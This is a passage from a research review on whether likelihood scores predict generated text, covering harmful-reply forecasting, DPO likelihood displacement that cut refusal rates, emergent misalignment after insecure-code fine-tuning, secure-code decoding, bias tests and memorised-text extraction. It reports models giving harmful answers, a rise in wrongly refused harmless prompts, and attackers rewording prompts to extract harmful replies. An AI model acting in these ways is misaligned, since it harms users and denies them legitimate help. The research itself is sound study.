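The researchers drew only 100 or 500 replies per prompt, so the measured shares covered a much narrower range than the probabilities of a fixed sentence. They also forecast for fewer prompts. The small error for sampled replies therefore doesn't mean that sampled behavior is easier to predict. A better comparison is with the assumption that no prompt will be worse than the worst one in the test set. That assumption was wrong by a factor of about 3, so the forecast captured much of the increase. When the maximum was below 50% in the test set but the true maximum rose above it, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

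The same kind of line fits both the fixed sentence's probabilities and the sampled behavior, but these results don't show that the two agree about individual prompts. Jones and colleagues don't report whether the prompts that gave the fixed sentence the highest probability also produced the most harmful sampled replies. They also used different models for the two experiments, sampling replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and making the fixed-sentence forecasts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. An evaluator therefore can't use the fixed sentence's probabilities to decide which prompts are dangerous without first checking them against sampled replies.

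Even the sampled measure is an approximation, because it only checks each reply for a key word. It counts a refusal that mentions the word as harmful and useful instructions that avoid it as safe. Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a more efficient way to measure the actual probability of a harmful reply, and the estimates by Angell and colleagues could now replace the fixed sentence in these forecasts.

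The forecasts also show how small risks add up across prompts. If prompt $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of producing a harmful reply and each prompt gets one reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

This can be close to 1 even if every $p_i$ is tiny. Forecasts of this total from 1,000 prompts were typically off by a factor of 20.

All of these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues note that attackers may instead adapt their prompts to the model's replies. An attacker who keeps rewording a request in this way could get a harmful reply much sooner than the forecasts predict.

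## Do training and decoding methods that favour safe text make models write it?

Training and decoding methods that favour safe text do not reliably make models write it. In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals to harmful answers, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The training widened the gap between the preferred and rejected replies but made the preferred ones less likely. Methods that act during decoding have had modest success. One such method, which has a small security model choose some of the tokens, raised the share of working, secure programs for all six code models tested, but even the best model produced such a program only about 20% of the time.

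### A loss that depends only on the gap

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular way to train a model on human judgments. Each training example has a prompt $q$, a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$. In the form given by Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, the loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P(y^+ \mid q)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid q)} - \log\frac{P(y^- \mid q)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid q)}\right]\right)$$

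Here $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the reference model, usually the model before DPO, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The bracket measures how much the gap in log-likelihood between the two replies has widened since training began, and the loss falls as the gap widens.

The loss takes no account of where the two log-likelihoods end up. Subtracting 10 from both makes each reply about 22,000 times less likely and leaves the loss exactly the same. Here is an invented example with $\beta = 0.1$:

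| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the preferred reply | −20 | −25 |
| Log-likelihood of the rejected reply | −21 | −40 |
| Gap | 1 | 15 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.22 |

The loss has fallen by two thirds, but the preferred reply is about 148 times less likely than before.

This alone is weak evidence of what the model will write, because it was already very unlikely to write either reply. If other wordings of the same refusal become more likely, the model is as safe as before.

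### Where the probability goes

Several teams had noticed that preferred replies lose probability during DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave the first full account of why this happens and how it affects a model's behavior. They call the effect likelihood displacement, and describe it as benign if the replies that gain probability are as good as the preferred one and catastrophic if they are much worse.

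The simplest experiment used one prompt at a time. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the replies were one token long. The probability of a one-token reply is also the rate at which the model gives it when sampled at temperature 1. The table shows the largest drop in this probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
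|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |

The first row is harmless, but in the others the model became more likely to give the opposite answer.

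Razin and colleagues trace this to how a model computes logits. The model represents the context as one list of numbers and each token as another, and a token's logit is the inner product of its list with the context's. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training moves the context's numbers in the direction of "No" minus "Never". Whatever the two words have in common cancels out in that subtraction, including most of what makes them negative answers.

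Suppose each token has two numbers, the first of which measures roughly how negative the answer is. "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, 0) and "Yes" is (−2, 1). The context starts at (1, 1), and each training step adds "No" minus "Never", which is (−1, 1), to it.

| Token | Before training | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 49.5% | 46.8% | 1.8% |
| Never | 49.5% | 6.3% | 0.03% |
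| Yes | 0.9% | 46.8% | 98.2% |

The gap in log-likelihood between "No" and "Never" grows from 0 to 2 and then to 4, so the loss keeps falling even as the model comes to answer "Yes". "Never" is more negative than "No", so moving away from it also moves the model towards "Yes". Real training also changes the tokens' numbers, which this example keeps fixed.

### Training on refusals that reduced refusals

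Razin and colleagues then tested full replies to unsafe prompts from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. They had each model write two replies per prompt, and a judge model labelled each reply as a refusal or an answer. They marked refusals as preferred over answers, and used a reward model to choose when both replies had the same label. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusals fell by similar amounts on prompts held out from training.

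The models already refused most of the prompts, so both replies were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training therefore mostly lowered the likelihood of one refusal relative to another, such as "Never" relative to "No".

To predict which pairs cause displacement, the researchers derived a similarity score from the model's internal numbers. Let $h^+_k$ be the numbers for the context just before token $k$ of the preferred reply, and $h^-_k$ the same for the rejected reply. The score is

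$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\ \sum_k h^-_k \Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \sum_k h^+_k \Big\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the model represents the two replies similarly. Computing the score takes only a forward pass over the data. The researchers trained models on 512-pair groups with different scores, and the models trained on higher-scoring groups always lost more log-likelihood on the preferred replies. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other did not predict displacement.

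When DPO trained on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, it raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more made refusals fall again. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred reply's likelihood also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did.

Filtering changes the mix of training pairs as well as the amount of displacement. The low-scoring pairs tended to contain one refusal and one answer, and only such pairs train a model to refuse rather than how to word a refusal. Simply keeping the mixed pairs might achieve much of the same effect without the score.

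### Later evidence and attempted fixes

*DPO-Shift* (2025) also finds displacement in test data, where DPO lowers the average likelihood of both preferred and rejected replies. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the preferred reply's log-likelihood rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected reply's falls throughout, so whether displacement appears can depend on when training stops.

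In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of individual replies while training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts. Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass through the data, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. They proposed a loss function called SquaredPO, which multiplies $\beta$ for each reply by $P_{\text{ref}}/P$. If a preferred reply falls to half its original probability, its $\beta$ doubles, so a further fall is penalized more. Preferred summaries still lost probability with SquaredPO, but they lost less, and only 4.21% of those that fell at first kept falling.

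GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries with those of the original model:

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided the damage from long training, but its 51% win rate means the summaries were hardly better than before training. The experiment also measured the quality of the summaries, not their safety.

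Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, studied GRPO, a method that has a model write several answers to a question, then makes the correct ones more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. For each maths question, they applied one update to a fresh copy of the model, and many correct answers barely gained likelihood or lost some. The smallest gains came on questions where the incorrect answers were nearly right. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) analyzes the same effect in agents trained to use a search tool.

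When Deng and colleagues removed the penalty on incorrect answers, the likelihood of known correct answers rose far more than with ordinary GRPO. But the resulting model scored 1.3% lower on average than one trained with ordinary GRPO, so the larger rise in likelihood did not make the model write correct answers more often. Reducing the penalty only on the tokens that most harmed correct answers did improve performance, in models of up to 3 billion parameters.

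Shi, Land and Locatelli (2024) found in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that slightly lower likelihood for the training replies tends to make outputs more varied and to help with new prompts. They treat a drop in the combined probability of the most likely next tokens as a warning sign.

DPO can also make a model safer. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), training on purpose-built safety pairs raised the rate of safe replies from 86.0% to 94.2% on one set of prompts and from 96.0% to 97.0% on another. It also raised the rate of wrongly refused harmless prompts from 8% to 19% in a test of excessive caution. For code, *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) reports almost no effect. A small Qwen model wrote secure code 88.9% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning on good examples, and 88.3% after DPO was added.

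Researchers have not settled on a fix for displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes it as a critical issue for DPO and related methods, and notes that filtering out pairs of similar replies may discard useful information.

### Ranking replies correctly and writing good ones

DPO is meant to make preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones. But when Chen and colleagues tested four chat models, including Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, on the AlpacaFarm dataset, the models gave the preferred reply the higher log-likelihood in only 40% to 42% of pairs. Preferred replies are usually longer, which lowers their log-likelihood, as it did for security patches. Dividing log-likelihood by length raised the figure to 53% or 54%, barely better than chance.

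Training can greatly reduce the DPO loss and still leave the rejected reply ranked above the preferred one. Suppose the rejected reply starts with a log-likelihood 50 higher than the preferred one, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If training narrows that lead by 30, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05, but the rejected reply still scores 20 higher. The loss would have to fall below 0.007 to reverse the order. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs had switched order when the loss on new data was lowest.

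They also tested whether a model that ranks replies more accurately also writes better ones. At several stages of training, they generated replies to 500 prompts and had a GPT-4 judge compare them with a baseline. Early on, ranking accuracy and the win rate rose together. Once the model had moved far enough from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, so a developer who tracked only the training pairs' scores would have missed the decline.

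A model can also rank pairs poorly and still write safely. Llama 2 7B's chat model was one of the four models that ranked pairs at close to chance, but in Qi and colleagues' tests it began nearly all its replies to harmful instructions with a refusal.

### Scores after training on insecure code

Training can also make a model less safe by accident. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models fine-tuned on insecure code began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) computed the log-likelihoods of existing texts under one of these models and under Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the model it was fine-tuned from. The table gives averages over 400 texts from each dataset. The percentages, calculated from the published log-likelihoods, show how much closer to zero those values moved after fine-tuning.

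| Texts | Log-likelihood before | After | Change | Entropy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless* | | | | |
| Ordinary code | −91 | −39 | 57% | 0.74 → 0.96 |
| Truthful answers | −77 | −34 | 56% | 1.14 → 1.40 |
| Helpful answers, first set | −124 | −82 | 34% | 1.11 → 1.38 |
| Helpful answers, second set | −184 | −124 | 32% | 1.01 → 1.21 |
| *Harmful* | | | | |
| Insecure code | −105 | −18 | 83% | 0.65 → 0.79 |
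| Help with harmful requests | −235 | −165 | 30% | 1.14 → 1.25 |
| Harmful conversations | −557 | −376 | 33% | 1.35 → 1.57 |
| Answers to toxic questions | −712 | −636 | 11% | 1.09 → 1.16 |
| Veiled prejudice | −187 | −101 | 46% | 1.30 → 1.60 |

Harmful and harmless texts both became more likely, and entropy rose on all nine datasets. The likelihood of the harmful texts rose more in absolute terms, but they were mostly less likely to begin with. Apart from the insecure code, the kind of text the model was trained on, the harmful texts had no larger percentage gains than the harmless ones. Giordani likewise finds no significant difference between the two groups.

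The scores therefore didn't reflect the change in behavior. Giordani did not sample new answers and relied on Betley and colleagues for evidence that the model had become misaligned. The main text illustrates the change with a single harmful reply about wishing to kill dangerous humans. The insecure-code model assigns this reply a much higher likelihood than the original model does, but harmless replies gained likelihood too, so the example doesn't show a specific shift towards harm. A better test would score a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request.

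Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, made a comparison closer to this one. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical, financial or sports advice. For nine prompts, they calculated the average log-likelihood per token of a misaligned reply minus that of an aligned one. They then sampled 16 replies to each prompt and had another model judge them. They repeated both measurements after replacing the outputs of a few attention heads linked to misalignment with those of the same heads in the original model.

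| Training data | Score difference | Misaligned replies | Score difference, heads replaced | Misaligned replies, heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | −0.009 | 38.9% | −0.066 | 22.9% |
| Finance | 0.013 | 50.7% | −0.107 | 12.5% |
| Sports | −0.022 | 41.7% | −0.122 | 11.1% |

Here the scores and the sampled replies changed together, and the model with the largest drop in score difference also had the largest drop in misaligned replies. The evidence is encouraging but limited. It comes from three related models and nine prompts, and the researchers replaced three heads for the scores but five for the sampling. The scored replies also came from the medical model, so they resembled what these models write. Haseeb and Tahir caution that the score difference does not directly estimate how often a model writes misaligned replies. When the difference was near zero, the rate of misaligned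 replies ranged from 39% to 51%.

The likelihood of the narrow training data is also little help in preventing misalignment on other questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule but did not find strong runs that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned on those questions.

### A security expert during decoding

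Instead of retraining a code model, developers can change how it picks tokens. In co-decoding, a small model trained on secure code, called the expert, runs alongside the main model. In an existing method called CoSec+, the system draws a candidate token $x$ from the expert's probabilities $S$ and compares them with the main model's probabilities $B$. It uses the candidate if

$$\min\left(1, \frac{B(x)}{S(x)}\right) > 0.3$$

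and otherwise draws a token from the main model.

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CoGATE*, point out that this rule treats confidence backwards, because the system is more likely to reject a token when the expert is more confident in it. Suppose the main model gives a token a probability of 0.1. If the expert gives it 0.8, the ratio is 0.125 and the system rejects the token. If the expert gives it only 0.2, the ratio is 0.5 and the system accepts it. A completely uncertain expert would spread its probability evenly over, for example, 50,000 tokens. The system would then accept any token it drew with a probability above 6 in a million under the main model, so the expert would add randomness without making the output more secure.

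The rule doesn't accept a low-confidence expert's tokens more often overall. Most tokens drawn at random are too unlikely under the main model to pass the test, while a candidate always passes when two confident models agree on it. Random tokens do the most damage when both models have low confidence, because many tokens then pass.

Before the comparison, CoGATE measures the expert's confidence, either as the probability of its top token or from its entropy, and ignores the expert at that step if the confidence is below a threshold. Hu and colleagues tested this on CWEval, where a program must pass both functional and security tests. The table shows results for the entropy version. The first figure in each cell is the score for a single program, and the second is for ten tries.

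| Model | Alone | CoSec+ | CoGATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B | 7.9% / 27.5% | 9.8% / 30.8% | 10.9% / 33.1% |
| CodeGen-6.1B | 10.5% / 34.6% | 11.2% / 36.8% | 12.6% / 44.4% |
| StarCoder-1B | 8.1% / 27.9% | 10.0% / 31.0% | 11.1% / 33.3% |
| StarCoder-7B | 10.9% / 29.6% | 12.7% / 32.8% | 13.1% / 35.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 9.2% / 30.2% | 11.0% / 33.4% | 12.4% / 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 13.6% / 41.0% | 16.4% / 44.2% | 19.8% / 56.8% |

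The paper's headline gain of 12.6 percentage points over CoSec+ is for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B with ten tries. When only the first program counts, the gain is 3.4 points for that model and 0.4 to 1.4 points for the others. Tuning may account for part of the gain, since the researchers chose each model family's confidence threshold to maximize the ten-try score on a separate part of the same benchmark.

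Results on other tests were mixed. On a set of security tasks similar to the expert's training data, StarCoder-1B wrote secure code 56.4% of the time with CoSec+, 40.9% on its own, and 37.7% with the entropy version of CoGATE. StarCoder-7B solved 15.2% of ordinary programming tasks on the first try with CoGATE, compared with 19.5% without any expert.

The best evidence that the expert's confidence matters comes from an experiment with StarCoder-7B. The researchers stopped it partway through a program, let either the expert or the main model influence the next token, and then completed the program 25 times from each starting point. When the expert's confidence in its top token had to exceed a threshold of about 0.5 to 0.7, its influence made the finished programs more likely to pass both kinds of test. At a threshold of 0.1, which let through many low-confidence suggestions, the expert's influence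 made them less likely to pass. Above 0.9, the expert had almost no influence.

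## What have tests in translation, social bias and memorised text found?

Likelihood accurately predicted exact copies of memorized passages, but was a poor predictor of generated text in tests of translation and social bias. In 250 memorization tests, the chance of reproducing a passage, calculated from one scoring pass, matched the rate researchers observed when they sampled 1,000 times. A 2019 translation system assigned its highest likelihood to an empty text for 51.8% of sentences, but never produced an empty translation with ordinary decoding. In a study of gender bias, the chat model that looked least biased on three scores wrote the least biased text in only two of nine comparisons.

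### The most likely translation was often empty

A translation system assigns a probability to every possible translation of a sentence, so one might expect the most probable translation to be a good one. Finding the most probable one is hard, because there are more possible 20-word translations than atoms in the observable universe. So translation systems usually relied on beam search, which extends a fixed number of partial translations at each step and keeps only the most probable results. Beam search can miss the most probable translation, because it may start with unlikely words.

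Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. Every added token lowers a text's log-likelihood, so their search can abandon a partial translation once it scores below the best complete translation found so far. When no partial translations remain, the best complete translation is the most probable one. The table compares this exact search with two ordinary methods. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

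| Method | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search with 10 partial texts | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The ordinary search methods worked well only because they usually failed to find the most probable translation. For English sentences longer than 40 tokens, that translation was almost always empty. With a larger and better system, it was still empty for 25.8% of sentences.

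An empty translation is just the end-of-text marker, so its probability is that of one token. Suppose this marker has a probability of 0.001 at the start, and each token of a good 20-token translation has a probability of 0.7. The good translation has a probability of $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.0008, so the empty one ranks higher. Sampling would produce an empty translation only about once in 1,000 tries, and greedy decoding would never produce one, because the first token of the good translation is more likely than the end marker.

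Correcting for length removes much of the problem. Stahlberg and Byrne repeated the search on about half of the sentences, where beam search scored 37.0 BLEU. Exact search scored 27.2 without a correction and 36.4 when they divided log-likelihood by length. When they considered only translations as long as the human one, the most probable translation scored 37.9, slightly better than beam search. This requires knowing the right length in advance, but it suggests likelihood was a reasonable guide to quality among translations of equal length.

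### Why a bad text can come first

One cause was a training technique called label smoothing, which teaches a model to leave some probability for tokens other than the correct one. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) reports that label smoothing lowers the probability of each token in the human translation by about 5 percentage points. If the probability falls from 0.60 to 0.55 at each of 30 tokens, the whole translation becomes about 14 times less likely. The empty translation has only one token, so it avoids this repeated reduction.

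Better training can't necessarily solve the problem. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that even a perfectly trained model can have a useless text as its most likely output. They imagine a sentence with 20 equally good translations, and training data in which a share $\epsilon$ of the examples contains one of 10 bad outputs instead. A bad output becomes the most probable text when

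$$\frac{\epsilon}{10} > \frac{1-\epsilon}{20}$$

Here, a bad output ranks first only if more than a third of the examples are bad. But a scientific paper might have $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, in which case a share of about $8 \times 10^{-30}$ is enough. If one in a trillion training examples were bad, a perfect model would rank a bad output first but produce a bad output only once in a trillion samples.

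When small errors are spread over a whole text, the most likely text instead has fewer errors than a typical sample, as with the missing bounds checks in an earlier example. If every word in a 100-word story has a 10% chance of a spelling mistake, the most likely story has no mistakes, but a typical sample has about ten.

### Do newer models still do this?

Yoshida and colleagues extended exact search to larger models, including Meta's LLaMA-7B and two versions of it that other developers had trained to follow instructions or chat. The table shows how often the most probable output was empty.

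| Model | Task | Empty |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Chinese to English translation | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, trained on short stories | Completing a story | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | Following instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca, based on LLaMA-7B | Following instructions | 16.0% |
| Guanaco, based on LLaMA-7B | Following instructions | 7.7% |

Further training made empty outputs much less common, but some outputs were still useless. Alpaca's most probable output was the placeholder "<nooutput>" for 46 of 1,000 prompts, and Guanaco's was often part of the prompt.

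The results also support the explanation based on the number of good answers. When LLaMA's most probable output was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with one correct answer. For Alpaca and Guanaco, the prompts with empty outputs were generally more open-ended. In translation, the probability of an empty output fell as sentences grew longer, but the probability of any particular good translation fell faster.

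These models date from 2023 or earlier, and no exact search on a current model appears to have been published. Training on instructions and preferences concentrates probability on fewer replies, as the branching factors in an earlier section showed, so empty outputs may now be rarer. The argument about many good answers still applies to open-ended tasks.

Very likely text can also be repetitive. Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Holtzman and colleagues in which GPT-2 produced poor text under beam search, and other work in which human ratings stopped tracking likelihood among the most likely texts. Eikema and Aziz (2020), among others, argued against judging a model by its single most likely output because that output has such a small probability.

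Likelihood can still be useful after a filter removes the bad texts. When Yoshida and colleagues fixed the length of translations at up to 12 tokens, the most probable ones were nearly always fluent, provided the length allowed a full sentence. For LLaMA-7B, they used a classifier to steer beam search away from bad outputs. The resulting texts were more likely than those from ordinary beam search, and human raters judged them better.

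### Scoring stereotyped sentences

Tests of social bias often score pairs of sentences. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) contains pairs that differ in only a few words, where one sentence expresses a stereotype about a disadvantaged group. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) gives the example "people who live in trailers are alcoholics" and the same sentence with "mansions" instead of "trailers". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher likelihood.

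This is another forced choice between texts that a chatbot might almost never write. The score can also reflect how common the words are. The survey compares the probabilities of "trailers" and "mansions" in the same sentence, and one could be more likely simply because people write more often about living in that kind of home.

*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared bias measures taken from five language models with the gender bias the models showed when trained to predict people's occupations from their biographies. Some measures correlated strongly with that bias, but CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly. The study used too few models to estimate the correlations precisely, and it tested occupation prediction rather than text generation.

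Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, compared scores with longer pieces of writing. They tested seven chat or instruction-following models, three from the Llama 2 family and four from Google's Flan-PaLM. One test gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and added up the probabilities of male and female words as the next word. They then rescaled the two totals to sum to one. From these they calculated two measures over all occupations $o$:

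$$\text{neutrality} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o |p_o^m - p_o^f| \qquad \text{skew} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o (p_o^m - p_o^f)$$

Here $p_o^m$ and $p_o^f$ are the male and female shares, and $O$ is the number of occupations. If a model always made engineers male and nurses female, and the test had equal numbers of each, the neutrality measure would be 1, the worst possible value, but the skew would be 0.

For a third measure, the model had to say whom the pronoun referred to in sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The measure was how much more probability the model gave the correct answer when the sentence matched a gender stereotype than when it went against one.

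For the written comparison, the models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and short texts for people learning English, each about someone in one of 40 occupations. The researchers sampled 30 or 64 texts per task and occupation and classified each person as male or female by the pronouns used. The 13-billion-parameter model had the least bias of the Llama 2 models on all three scored measures.

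| Measure | Written tasks in which the 13-billion-parameter model was also least biased |
|---|---|
| Neutrality | English exercises |
| Skew | Bedtime stories |
| Stereotype | None |

Choosing among the three models at random would give three matches out of nine on average, so two matches is no better than chance. But nine comparisons are too few to rule out a weak relationship. Even if the scores identified the least biased model half the time, there would be about a 9% chance of two or fewer matches, assuming the comparisons were independent. The Flan-PaLM results were similar. Lum and colleagues also cite six earlier comparisons of this kind, including *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, and conclude that these studies mostly found little practical value in measures taken from the models themselves.

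The disagreement probably arises mainly because writing a bedtime story is a different task from choosing the word after "accountant is", not because the scores use probabilities. Lum and colleagues point out that repeatedly sampling that word would eventually give the same shares as the probabilities. The scores therefore describe what the model writes in that position. Results also differed across the three written tasks, so even measuring bias in generated stories wouldn't show how biased a model's English exercises are.

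*Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) likewise found inconsistent results when it adapted a multiple-choice bias test into story prompts. The study replaced the characters' descriptions with neutral placeholders and had models continue the stories.

### The same questions, scored and generated

Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, came closer to isolating the effect of scoring. They assigned Llama 3.1 8B identities such as "female" or "migrant" and tested whether its accuracy on up to 1,800 knowledge questions changed. They ran the same prompts two ways: in one, the model wrote the letter of its answer at a temperature of 0.1, and in the other, they chose the letter that gave the full text the highest average log-likelihood.

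The scored results were more stable, with an average standard deviation of 0.013 compared with 0.020 for generated answers. They also showed smaller differences between identities. The researchers conclude that generation adds noise.

Some of this noise may come from questions where two answers are almost equally likely. Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.30, "B" has 0.28 and both other letters are much less likely. Scoring always selects "A", but at a temperature of 0.1 the model writes "B" about a third of the time. The scored result is steadier because it leaves out variation that users would see, so its stability is not evidence that it predicts bias in written answers.

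The choice of task had a much larger effect than the choice between scoring and generation. When four other models generated answers to the knowledge questions, only 2 of 720 comparisons between identities showed a significant difference in accuracy after correction for multiple tests. When the researchers instead described the user's identity and asked the same models what salary to request, 111 of 400 comparisons (27.8%) showed a significant difference. In most tests that combined several traits, the models suggested a significantly higher salary for a male Asian expatriate than for a female Hispanic refugee. The knowledge questions would not have revealed this bias even with perfect scoring.

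### The probability of copying a memorized passage

For memorized text, researchers often care about a specific string, such as a phone number or a paragraph from a book. The usual test gives a model the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data, then checks whether the model reproduces the next 50 exactly under greedy decoding. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, instead used teacher forcing to calculate the probability of that 50-token continuation.

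The earlier formula for repeated tries then gives the chance of producing the passage at least once in a given number of samples. The score has to use the same settings as the sampling it predicts. Hayes and colleagues used top-k sampling, which here draws only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so they rescaled the probabilities of those tokens to sum to one before scoring. They checked the calculation on 250 Wikipedia passages by sampling 1,000 continuations of each from the open model Pythia 6.9B. The observed chance of seeing each passage at least once matched the prediction.

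Greedy decoding missed many passages that sampling could produce. In one example with Pythia 12B, every token of the target was the model's top choice except one, which ranked second. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token there and never returned to the original text. Sampling reproduced the whole passage with a probability of 16.2%, or about once in six tries.

The researchers then tested 10,000 emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, which were part of the training data:

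| Model | Copied by greedy decoding | Can be copied by sampling, given enough tries |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk from someone who samples a model only a few times. For the smaller Pythia model, sampling would take about 170 tries per email to reproduce as many emails as greedy decoding did, each with 99.9% certainty. The choice of method also changed which model looked riskier. Pythia 1B reproduced more emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but GPT-Neo reproduced more under sampling at every number of tries.

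### Whole books and near-copies

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied the method to 200 books and 14 models. At every tenth character of each book, they calculated the probability of a 50-token passage given the 50 tokens before it. They then measured how much of the book was covered by passages whose probability exceeded a threshold. Most models had memorized little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, had memorized substantial parts of some famous ones.

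| Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |

Each probability assumes that the prompt contains the 50 preceding tokens of the original, so these figures don't mean that a user who asks for the book would get 43% of it. In a separate test, however, the researchers recovered nearly all of the Harry Potter book, almost word for word, from a prompt containing only its first few words. They used a deterministic method, so the result did not depend on random sampling.

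Counting only exact matches can also miss almost identical copies. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, counted any continuation within five token edits of the original. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, LLaMA 13B had a 0.143 probability of writing the exact text, but at least a 0.716 probability of writing a near-copy. They calculated this lower bound by using beam search to find up to 800 likely continuations and adding up the probabilities of those within five edits.

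For 1,289 passages from the novel, Llama 2 70B had zero probability of writing the exact text but a probability of at least 0.001 of writing a near-copy. This can happen under top-k sampling when one token of the original is not among the 40 most probable. In one example from the paper, the near-copy has an extra space after a dash, a change that would hardly matter to a copyright holder.

The same pattern appeared in 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B. The table shows the share that the model copied under greedy decoding, and the share that it had a probability of at least 0.001 of copying under sampling.

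| Method | Exact copies | Copies within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Sampling | 1.42% | 2.57% |

### Memorized but almost impossible to produce

A model can give a passage an unusually high probability that is still far too low for the passage to be likely to appear in its output. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) test separately for unusually high probability by comparing each book with a newer one by the same author, published after the model was trained. They removed quotations of older works from the newer book, then used the highest probability of any remaining passage as a threshold. Passages in the older book that scored above it were evidence of memorization, since ordinary predictability had not produced such high scores in the newer book.

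For Llama 3.1 70B and *The Da Vinci Code*, the threshold was about $10^{-21}$, and by this standard the model had memorized 68.5% of the book. Only 12.3% of the book lay in passages that the model would reproduce exactly with 95% probability within 100,000 tries. For a passage at the threshold, reaching 95% would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ tries, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand tries per second. A likelihood that low can therefore be strong evidence that the model learned a passage, even though the model will practically never write it.

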